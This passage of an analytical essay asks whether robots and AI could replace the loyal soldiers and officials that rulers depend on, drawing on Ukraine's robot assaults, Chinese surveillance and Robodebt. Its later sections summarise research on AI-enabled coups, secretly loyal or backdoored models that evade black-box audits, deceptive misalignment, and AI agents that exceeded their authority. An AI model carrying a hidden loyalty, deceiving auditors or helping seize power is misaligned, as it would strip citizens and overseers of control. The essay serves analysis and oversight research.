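A smaller force would not necessarily save the ruler money, because the loyalty price formula does not depend on a force's size. If 200 operators controlled as much firepower as 10,000 soldiers and had the same chance of success in a coup, the ruler would owe them the same total, or fifty times as much each. They might cost more, since 200 people in one building can agree on a plot more easily than 10,000 in scattered barracks. The guards and records that the comment describes would bring the price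 back down. The ruler would gain most clearly in recruitment, because he could fill the whole force with people he already trusts.

### The staff behind Ukraine's robots

The example assumes that one operator can replace 50 soldiers. Ukraine's early robot attacks needed far more people. In December 2024 the Khartiia Brigade of Ukraine's National Guard attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, using only aerial drones and ground robots. *Inside the first ever all-drone assault by Ukraine*, a Counteroffensive article based on interviews with the unit's officers, reports that fewer than 100 soldiers ran about 30 machines. Each drone had its own pilot, and the other soldiers planned the attack, handled supplies and gave support. They rehearsed three times for the operation, which lasted an hour or two.

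That comes to roughly three people per machine, so each machine would have to do the work of 150 soldiers to match the example. If each machine replaced only one soldier, a force of 10,000 would need 30,000 people, and the ruler would have to draw them from a population of 1.5 million.

These figures leave out the infantry who rushed in afterwards to secure the position. Severini's *War by Other Means* (2026) describes the attackers setting up a defensive perimeter with no Ukrainians on the battlefield. But UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s First Robot-Only Assault*, based on interviews with the soldiers involved, mentions a follow-up assault to secure the ground. All these accounts ultimately depend on the brigade, including the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 20, 2024* (2024), which relied on the brigade's spokesperson.

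In the summer of 2025 another unit, NC-13 of the Third Assault Brigade, used drones and robots to capture a Russian position and take prisoners. The unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, told Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, that no infantry took part and nobody fired a shot. Washington Monthly (2026), whose reporter visited the unit, gives a different account of what seems to be the same capture. It reports that the machines blasted the dugout until the Russians held up a cardboard sign asking to surrender, and that a Ukrainian soldier approached once they were lying on the ground. President Volodymyr Zelensky announced the capture only in April 2026, so his announcement can easily be mistaken for news of a second one.

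The reporter also watched a raid in the summer of 2026. A commander, a navigator and three operators sent three small robots packed with explosives towards a Russian bunker about 50 kilometres from their command centre. After five hours, when the robots were a few kilometres from the target, a single Russian drone hit two of them, and the explosion destroyed the third. NC-13 says that 75 percent of its robots reach their targets and complete their missions.

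Five people for three robots means fewer people per robot than at Lyptsi, but those five were only the team steering the robots that night. The unit also had a maintenance hub and a surveillance drone overhead. A start-up in Lviv built the robots and kept changing the design to suit the unit. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, connected the robots to their operators.

By the autumn of 2026 Ukraine may have been trying much larger robot attacks. Defence24's *28 robots for an assault* (2026) describes Russian reports that 28 ground robots attacked near Lyman, in eastern Ukraine, on 28 October. Twenty reportedly carried grenade launchers and eight explosive charges. The Russian sources say their side repelled the attack, and Ukraine's command had not confirmed the reports by 6 November. Ukrainian forces had used armed robots in the same area during an operation that, according to their commander,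 retook 277 square kilometres. It isn't clear how much of that was due to the robots.

In September, Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, launched an "Army of Robots" with the goal of taking a Russian position without infantry within a year, according to YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026). Since this is still a goal, Ukraine probably cannot yet do it routinely.

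### Supply runs and broken robots

Ground robots have replaced soldiers most clearly in carrying supplies and evacuating the wounded. Zelensky said that drones and robots completed more than 22,000 missions in three months in early 2026. Ground robots alone completed more than 25,000 in August, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. Zelensky exaggerated when he equated each mission with a life saved, since a soldier would have survived many of those trips. But Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) says robots now handle roughly 80 percent of front-line logistics, which is very dangerous work.

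The robots are also lost quickly. A Khartiia commander says in Mukhina's *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* (2026) that robots near Kupiansk now last three or four missions, down from 12 to 15, because of mines and Russian attack drones. Ukraine aims to build 50,000 ground robots a year. If each lasted only three or four missions, they could complete 150,000 to 200,000 missions a year, but at August's pace Ukraine would need 300,000. Most parts of the front are probably less deadly than Kupiansk, so these figures don't show that Ukraine is running out of robots. Still, an army of robots depends on a steady supply from factories, and those factories need workers to show up.

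Ukraine uses robots largely because it is short of soldiers. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that front-line units are often at only 50 to 60 percent of full strength, and that in some sectors at most 12 fighters hold 5 to 10 kilometres. In January Fedorov said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and around 2 million men were evading mobilisation. Refusal on that scale could destroy an army, but machines, along with mines and artillery, have helped Ukraine keep fighting. This is probably the best evidence so far for Roff's argument.

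Ukraine's experience may not carry over to a ruler who wants to use robots on his own people. Ukraine's operators are defending their country against an invader. Some are wounded veterans who re-enlisted, and the Third Assault Brigade has so many applicants that it turns many away. A dictator could not assume that people with the same skills would agree to steer a robot into a crowd of their neighbours.

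### Can machines hold territory?

In 2025 one robot with a heavy machine gun defended an intersection for 45 days, according to Ukraine's Third Army Corps. Its operators worked from a shelter about four kilometres behind the line, and drones flew overhead the whole time and sent them targets. The robot needed light maintenance and recharging every two days. Such a post would normally require several soldiers working in shifts.

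Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert at the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, doubts that ground robots can usually hold territory. He compares them to tanks without infantry. The 45-day defence is an exception, but the robot only had to keep attackers away from a crossroads. It could not search a cellar, question a resident or guard a prisoner.

RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) concludes that remote control protects the operator but does not drastically reduce the number of people an army needs. Most autonomous features help with particular tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions, so people still have to steer. Robots on wheels or tracks also get stuck where a soldier could climb or wade. The enemy can jam their radio links, and fibre-optic cables limit their range and can break.

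Gartzke (2019) described similar limits before the war in *Blood and robots*. He argued that armies had long replaced soldiers with tanks and aircraft but still needed human judgement on the battlefield. Remote control lets people exercise that judgement away from the front, and autonomy would reduce the need for it. According to Severini, both Russia and Ukraine have already used fully autonomous drones that killed people. If such systems become reliable, armies will need fewer pilots, but they will still need people to load and repair the machines.

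Zinkevych's goal for 2026 was to replace a third of Ukraine's infantry with drones and robots, which would still leave two-thirds in place. His deputy told Washington Monthly that armies will always need infantry because no machine can read a battlefield as a soldier can. That is accurate for Ukraine in 2026, but "always" is a forecast, and the deputy's experience covers only a few years of rapid change.

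### Crowds instead of armies

Robots would probably last longer against protesters than against Russia's army, because protesters have no mines, jammers or attack drones. One operator might then manage several machines, so the Lyptsi figure of three people per machine is probably too high for a city square. But to police a country, somebody also has to patrol streets, search houses, make arrests and run prisons.

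Quinlivan's figure for a conflict like Northern Ireland's is 20 police and soldiers per 1,000 inhabitants, or 400,000 in a country of 20 million. If only 2 people in 100 were reliably loyal, the ruler would have to recruit every loyal person in the country, including children. If machines let each person do the work of ten, he would need only 40,000, a tenth of the loyal population. Partial automation could therefore make a hated ruler much more secure, even if every machine still needed an operator. But nothing Ukraine has done so far comes close to a tenfold reduction in the number of people a whole force needs.

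The calculation also overstates how much loyalty a ruler needs. Rulers often need only enforcers who obey, as most of Reserve Police Battalion 101 did, so automation would help most where enforcers have started to disobey.

A ruler who controlled robots remotely would also need communications he could trust. If he shut down the internet and mobile networks during protests, as Iran did in January 2026, he would need a separate network for the robots, and technicians to keep it running.

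### Facial recognition in China

Surveillance can reduce the need for riot police by stopping people from gathering. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) tested whether facial recognition has this effect in China. According to ScienceBlog, the study matched 9,267 instances of political unrest between 2014 and 2020 with nearly 3 million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. It found that local governments bought more facial-recognition AI after unrest and that these purchases reduced later unrest.

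Governments buy facial-recognition AI where they expect unrest, so comparing cities with and without it would be misleading. Beraja and his co-authors therefore used the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. Weather that usually leads to more unrest had less effect in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This makes it more likely that the technology itself reduced unrest, although those places may also have tightened other controls. The unrest data come from news reports, which China censors, so some protests are probably missing. If censorship became stricter in the same places, the technology would look more effective than it was.

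A city with fewer protests does not necessarily have fewer police. A camera can identify someone at a demonstration, but an officer still has to check the match and make the arrest. If cameras save officers time, the city can dismiss some officers or have them watch more people. The study is therefore stronger evidence that surveillance makes each officer more effective than that a ruler can manage with far fewer officers.

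### Automating the clerks

Governing also takes large numbers of officials, and software already makes some of their decisions. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme compared welfare payments with tax records and sent out demands for repayment. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies between the two case by case. The new system spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, which gave wrong results for anyone with irregular work. It wrongly demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people before the government admitted in court that the method was unlawful.

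Robodebt shows that a government can harm people on a very large scale without many officials approving each decision. The work suited automation because the records were already digital and every case followed the same rule. Much of the paperwork of persecution is similar. For example, the German tax offices that seized the property of deported Jews applied regulations to lists of names.

Many other official tasks are harder to automate, such as inspecting a factory, settling a land dispute or finding out why a village has stopped paying taxes. Robodebt also depended on people outside the scheme, including the employers who reported wages and the banks that handled payments. Software that makes decisions can replace a clerk who might refuse to sign an order, but carrying out the order still requires other people's cooperation.

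### Dependence on the companies that build the machines

Severini argues that robotic warfare shifts a state's dependence on people from citizens to companies. An army of mostly robots would no longer have a problem with desertion and mutiny, but the companies that design, update and repair the robots could refuse to cooperate. He cites Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon and the refusal of Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, to let Ukraine use Starlink in waters off Crimea. He also describes how SpaceX and the Pentagon haggled during the war with Iran over the subscription used to control some of the military's drones, and the cost of each drone doubled.

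A government could seize such a company, but Severini thinks its best engineers would then leave and it would stop innovating, which would destroy its value. That is a serious problem for a country at war, because new jammers may make a year-old robot useless. It matters less to a ruler facing unarmed crowds, because he can keep using old machines for years if he can get spare parts. The companies may also be willing to help him. In China, according to MIT News, buying AI to suppress dissent also increases the country's capacity for innovation, so the companies involved have a commercial reason to keep selling it.

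## Whether machine loyalty would be more secure than human loyalty

Ukraine's robots still need pilots, mechanics and factory workers. If later machines needed hardly anyone, a ruler would have far fewer people to pay and watch, but his survival would depend on whether the machines obeyed him. Roman emperors and Ottoman sultans depended on their guards in the same way.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-Enabled Coups* that machines could be far more obedient than any guard, and describe how one person or a small group might use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. Their argument concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Nobody has built such systems, but the paper argues that they are likely enough to justify preparing safeguards now.

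### How a few people could control AI

An AI system with singular loyalty openly obeys one leader. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this by default, because there will be pressure for military and government systems to follow the law. But a head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, which gives him a respectable reason to ask for machines that obey him. In one of their scenarios, an army rushes robots into service during a crisis. The army has trained them to obey both the law and the head of state without deciding which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

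A leader could also use his own AI advisers to search in advance for legal arguments that the army's AI systems would accept, including loopholes that human officers would not take seriously.

Davidson and colleagues think an executive of a leading AI company is the person most likely to plant a secret loyalty in an AI system. In 2025 they judged that it would be very difficult to do this unnoticed in a prominent system, because the work needed so much technical labour. If AI systems take over AI research, an executive could order them to do the work, and there might be no human colleagues to notice. Those systems could then pass the loyalty on to each new generation, including one that the armed forces eventually bought.

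The third danger is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have much better AI than everyone else and use it to plan a takeover, hack into other people's weapons or design their own, even if no one had deployed robot soldiers. Davidson estimates a 40 percent chance that better software alone would bring as much AI progress as three recent years in the first four months after AI research becomes fully automated. A company a few months ahead could then have an enormous advantage. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, point out that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that develop them, where outsiders cannot see who uses them or for what. They recommend rules on which employees may use such systems, and a board to oversee them.

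A plotter could seize power without controlling the whole army. Davidson and colleagues note that 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and that 10 soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small groups succeed when other forces do not intervene, so a country could be at risk long before it had automated most of its army.

### The checks that soldiers provide

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar worry without assuming that anyone plots a coup. It argues that states have treated people tolerably well partly because they needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The police, intelligence services and army restrain a government in two ways. They could overthrow it, or let others do so, if it antagonised them too much or did too much harm to the population they come from. They can also refuse particular orders, as organisations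 or as individuals. AI would weaken both checks, and better surveillance would make it easier to stop a protest before it grew.

Long before AI, rulers weakened these checks by recruiting men with no relatives among the people they policed, as in Samarra and Bahrain. But the Turks of Samarra still had interests of their own, and they killed a caliph who threatened them. A machine has no relatives and might have no interests of its own.

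A country would lose less by automating its security forces if human refusal does little to restrain them now. Refusal mattered in Tunisia in 2011, but it saved few people at Józefów, and there is no sign that it restrained Iran's forces in January 2026.

### Who would want the prize

In the loyalty price formula, w ≥ pV − (1 − p)c, V is what power is worth to the guard. For an AI system that has no use for power, V is zero, so the right-hand side is never positive. The system would therefore stay loyal without any reward, however well armed it was, whereas human guards cost more as they became stronger.

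The people who train the system, update it or hold its passwords may want power as much as any Praetorian prefect did. Suppose one engineer can redirect the whole force on his own. If he values power at 100, would lose 20 if he failed and has a 0.6 chance of success, his loyalty price is 52, the same as the stronger guard's in the first example. Ten engineers who could each do this alone would cost 520 to keep loyal, more than five times what power is worth.

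Suppose that any change to the system needs the approval of all ten. They would have to share the prize, so each could expect only 10. The price of each is then (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 20) = −2, so the ruler need not pay any of them. The numbers are invented, and real plotters might not share equally, but the example shows that the ruler should worry most about how many people can act alone. A single guardsman could kill an emperor but needed the rest of the guard to choose the next one, whereas an engineer with the right access might be able to take control without anyone's help.

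Davidson and colleagues recommend precautions of this kind, such as having different teams control different stages of a model's development and having several people review all the code. Access to models without safeguards could also require more than one person's permission. They want these rules to bind even the most senior executives. A ruler who insists on sole control gives up much of this protection, because he has to trust whoever does the engineering unless he does it himself.

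A ruler who relies on AI enforcers also has to worry about attackers he cannot punish. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares who might tamper with a model and what would happen to them if caught. An insider faces prosecution, while a foreign state faces diplomatic consequences and possibly sanctions. The state also has the greatest skill and an almost unlimited budget, so the attacker most likely to succeed faces the lightest penalty.

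### Which human failures would return

The Praetorians and Janissaries asked each new ruler for a payment. An AI system would require no such payment, but its supplier might ask for more money whenever the contract came up for renewal, as SpaceX did with the Pentagon during the war with Iran. The supplier could charge more if the ruler could not replace it quickly.

Successions could still be dangerous. If a system obeys one named man, somebody has to decide whom it obeys when he dies. The German army's oath to Hitler had the same weakness because it was sworn to him personally. If the ruler names an heir in advance, the heir may grow impatient and try to take power early. If he doesn't, the technicians who can enter the next name could choose the next ruler, as the Praetorian guardsmen did when they carried Claudius to their camp and proclaimed him emperor.

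Guards also acquired interests that their rulers had not given them. The Janissaries married, opened shops and then fought reforms that threatened their income. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build up independent power, take bribes or challenge authority out of personal conviction. Nobody can yet guarantee such control. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives the example of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, which in July 2025 consulted Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. A widely used system can therefore show a bias towards one man without anyone admitting to having put it there. An AI system's behaviour could also change with its next update, rather than over the years a Janissary needed to acquire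 a family and a shop.

The trade-off between loyalty and competence might largely disappear with machines. In Egorov and Sonin's model, a ruler avoids the ablest vizier because that vizier would best judge when to betray him. An adviser with nothing to gain from betrayal could be as clever as the ruler liked. But Davidson and colleagues warn that AI systems usually know less than people do about their circumstances and are easier to fool. Major Remer changed sides on 20 July 1944 because he recognised Hitler's voice on the telephone. An impostor might deceive a machine with a false order or a false account of events, and every check on where an order came from would slow the machine down.

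Rulers could also still face a trade-off between loyalty and military strength. If inspectors need a year to examine each new model, a cautious ruler will keep using last year's machines while his enemies buy better ones. Saddam Hussein faced a similar choice over army exercises, which could make his troops better at fighting but also give them a chance to organize a coup.

Machines would not resent a rival force's better pay or equipment, as Egypt's or Yemen's officers might, but the people in charge of them still could. An army and an interior ministry that each ran their own robots would compete for budgets much as Sudan's army and the RSF competed for gold. If a ruler avoided this by putting all his machines under one command, he would lose the protection that rival forces provide, which saved Hafez al-Asad in 1984.

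A robot has no income of its own, as Hemedti had from gold, but the company that makes it has other customers. As the dispute over Claude showed, such a company can afford to refuse a government's terms. Davidson and colleagues imagine a much more independent company, which automates its own workforce, earns trillions of dollars and builds a huge number of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up, its chief executive has the robots build an army of small drones and takes over the country. Hemedti, by contrast, needed tens of thousands of men as well as the pick-up trucks he bought with his gold.

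The clearest advantage of machines would be that they keep fighting for a ruler who is losing, unlike Syria's soldiers in 2024. Machines have no families to go home to and no hope of a job under the next government, but the technicians who maintain them do. A new government may especially want to keep these technicians, which, in Paine's account, gives them a reason to stand aside. If they stop repairing and recharging the machines, the force will still shrink, though more slowly than Assad's did.

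### When every copy has the same flaw

Armies seldom fail all at once. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, some men obeyed orders to shoot, some hid among the trucks and a few refused. Copies of one AI model would behave much more alike. Suppose a ruler has ten units, each with a 10 percent chance of failing him. If the failures are independent, the chance that six or more units fail together is about 1 in 7,000. If all ten run the same model with the same flaw, there is a 1 in 10 chance that all ten fail. On average one unit in ten fails in both cases, but the second is far more likely to end his rule. Human failures are not fully independent either, since soldiers desert when they see others deserting, but even the rapid collapse of Assad's army took eleven days.

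An intruder could use such a flaw deliberately. Davidson and colleagues describe a coup in which someone with far better hacking tools than anyone else takes control of some military systems and disables the rest. Disabling the systems may be enough if the attacker has even a small force of his own. Davidson and colleagues expect many systems to share weaknesses if AI from one company designs most of them and reuses the same software in a hurry. A hacker would not need to persuade anyone, whereas Mahmud II had to win over the artillery before he could destroy the Janissaries.

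Tampering could also happen years before a ruler bought the system. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, considers an attacker who corrupts developers' training data so that the finished system secretly helps him seize power. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* is more measured, arguing that a secret loyalty could cause a catastrophe only if three conditions held at once, including that the attacker could train the system to be loyal to him. It still concludes that a state that subverted a widely used American model could gain a great deal of influence before the United States noticed.

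Finally, a system may fail to follow instructions even if no one has tampered with it. In 2026 leading developers disclosed that some of their AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, had exceeded their authority. An agent that oversteps its instructions to complete a task is not trying to seize power. But a ruler could still lose his throne if he wanted a square cleared quietly and his robots fired on the crowd, and he would have no officer to blame.

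A worse possibility is a system that pretends to be obedient while pursuing its own aims, which developers call deceptive misalignment. V would no longer be zero, and AI would lose its whole advantage over human guards. Davidson and colleagues think a coup that relied on such systems might succeed at first, until the systems took power from the person who had used them. Egypt's slave soldiers similarly took power from Sultan Turanshah, but unlike AI systems, they could not copy themselves.

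### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Rulers spied on their guards, and a ruler with AI guards would want to inspect them. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, May 2026) tested how well such inspection might work. The researchers gave a hidden loyalty to three sizes of Qwen-2.5, a freely available language model. Each version encouraged users with extreme views to take harmful action if it would help one particular politician, and otherwise behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the conversations that should have triggered it, and hardly ever appeared for a different politician.

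They then tried to expose the loyalty with five methods that require only exchanging text with the model. They collected 30 answers for each combination of method, model and level of knowledge.

| What the auditor knew | Answers that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| What sets this loyalty off | 0% |
| Whom this loyalty serves | 0–17%, depending on method and model |

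The highest figure, 17 percent, is 5 answers out of 30, so the exact rates are uncertain. Still, an auditor who suspected the right politician and asked that model the same kinds of question would have got several revealing answers in an afternoon. A ruler who already distrusts a particular general or executive is in roughly this position. He would do much worse against other versions of the model, for which Lamerton and Roger mixed the harmful examples into a much larger amount of ordinary training data. Those versions gave at most 1 revealing answer in 30, and the most diluted one gave none.

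A ruler who suspects everyone faces a much larger task. Testing 100 possible masters with 100 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per pair, would take 200,000 conversations. He might also accuse a machine that nobody has tampered with. When an automated auditor knew both the politician and the trigger, the smallest model seemed loyal in 70 percent of conversations even without tampering. Lamerton and Roger therefore recommend comparing each suspect with other politicians. When they did this with the simpler methods, their middle-sized model gave loyal answers 18 percent of the time for its real master and 4 to 8 percent for four others.

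Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random samples from each dataset for signs of tampering. When 12.5 percent of the data was harmful, 5 of the 7 samples with the highest rating were harmful. When about 3 percent was harmful, 1 of the 3 samples with the highest rating was. At the higher share, 100 random samples should include about a dozen harmful ones, so the highest rating probably missed more than half of them. But a single correct warning is enough to start an investigation. Davidson and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment by Marks and others, teams that could see the training data found a model's hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not.

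The supplier holds the data, so it has a great deal of power over the inspection. Lamerton and Roger also warn that a sophisticated attacker might use training data that looks harmless. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* adds that someone with access to the training process could tamper with the monitoring software. Saddam dealt with unreliable informers by hiring more of them, each reporting separately. A ruler could do the same with AI monitors, provided they did not all come from the company he was checking.

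Auditors are getting better at finding hidden behaviour in models. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret loyalties in world politics, and trained them not to confess. They found that an auditor's chance of success depended heavily on how a model had learned its behaviour and how thoroughly it had learned to deny it. In November, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reported that a newer method worked on all seven AuditBench models tested. The researchers had screened 13 models and kept only those that showed their hidden behaviour in more than half of the situations meant to trigger it, and much more often than an ordinary model did. This made the test clean, but a careful plotter would want a model that revealed its loyalty far less often.

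*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the paper that the research agenda summarises, gives some reason for optimism. It points out that a secret loyalty serves a specific person or organisation, so investigators have something definite to look for. So far, though, all these experiments have used loyalties and other behaviours that the researchers planted themselves. They show what auditors can find when someone already knows what is hidden, and a ruler would never be sure that an audit that found nothing meant the machine had no secret loyalty.

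### Several suppliers as a counterweight

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments use AI from several independent companies to develop military systems. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* gives governments similar advice and adds that the tools for evaluating a system should not come from its supplier. In this form of counterbalancing, systems from different companies could monitor one another, and no single company's hidden loyalty or faulty software would affect the whole force.

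Suppose each supplier has a 10 percent chance of delivering a compromised system, independently of the others. A ruler with one supplier has a 10 percent chance of losing control of his whole force. With four suppliers, each providing a quarter of the force, the chance that three or more are compromised is about 0.4 percent, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to 34 percent. Using four suppliers helps the ruler if the other three quarters of his force can stop a compromised quarter before it seizes him, and hurts him if they can't. Quinlivan's tests of strength and nearness therefore apply to robots as much as to the Saudi National Guard.

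Machines in a parallel force would also need a reason to resist a coup. In De Bruin's account, members of such a force resist to keep their jobs, but a machine has no career to protect. Its designers would have to build in the resistance, and decide in advance what counts as a coup and which commander to believe when two accuse each other of treason. Even if they got this right, two parts of an automated army might still fight each other in the streets, as the army and the RSF did in Khartoum.

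The suppliers may also be less independent than they look. Davidson and colleagues point out that several contractors could all use AI from a single company to design their products. In the example, the chance that all four are compromised would then go back up to 10 percent, the same as with one supplier.

If one company is far ahead, its rivals' systems may be too weak to monitor its own. The ruler must then choose between the best machines and machines he can check against each other, which is the loyalty-competence trade-off again. Keeping several leading developers in business also has drawbacks. Davidson and colleagues accept that bringing AI development into a single project could reduce the pressure to race, leave more money for safety and make it easier to stop foreign spies from stealing models. They still lean against it because of the risk of coups. They support this view with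 argument rather than data, and nobody has yet run an automated army with either one supplier or several.

Buying AI from several companies would protect a dictator from his suppliers just as well as it would protect a democracy. Davidson and colleagues therefore pair it with a rule that no single person should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need the approval of more than one, possibly with a veto for judges. A dictator could use several suppliers without adopting that rule.
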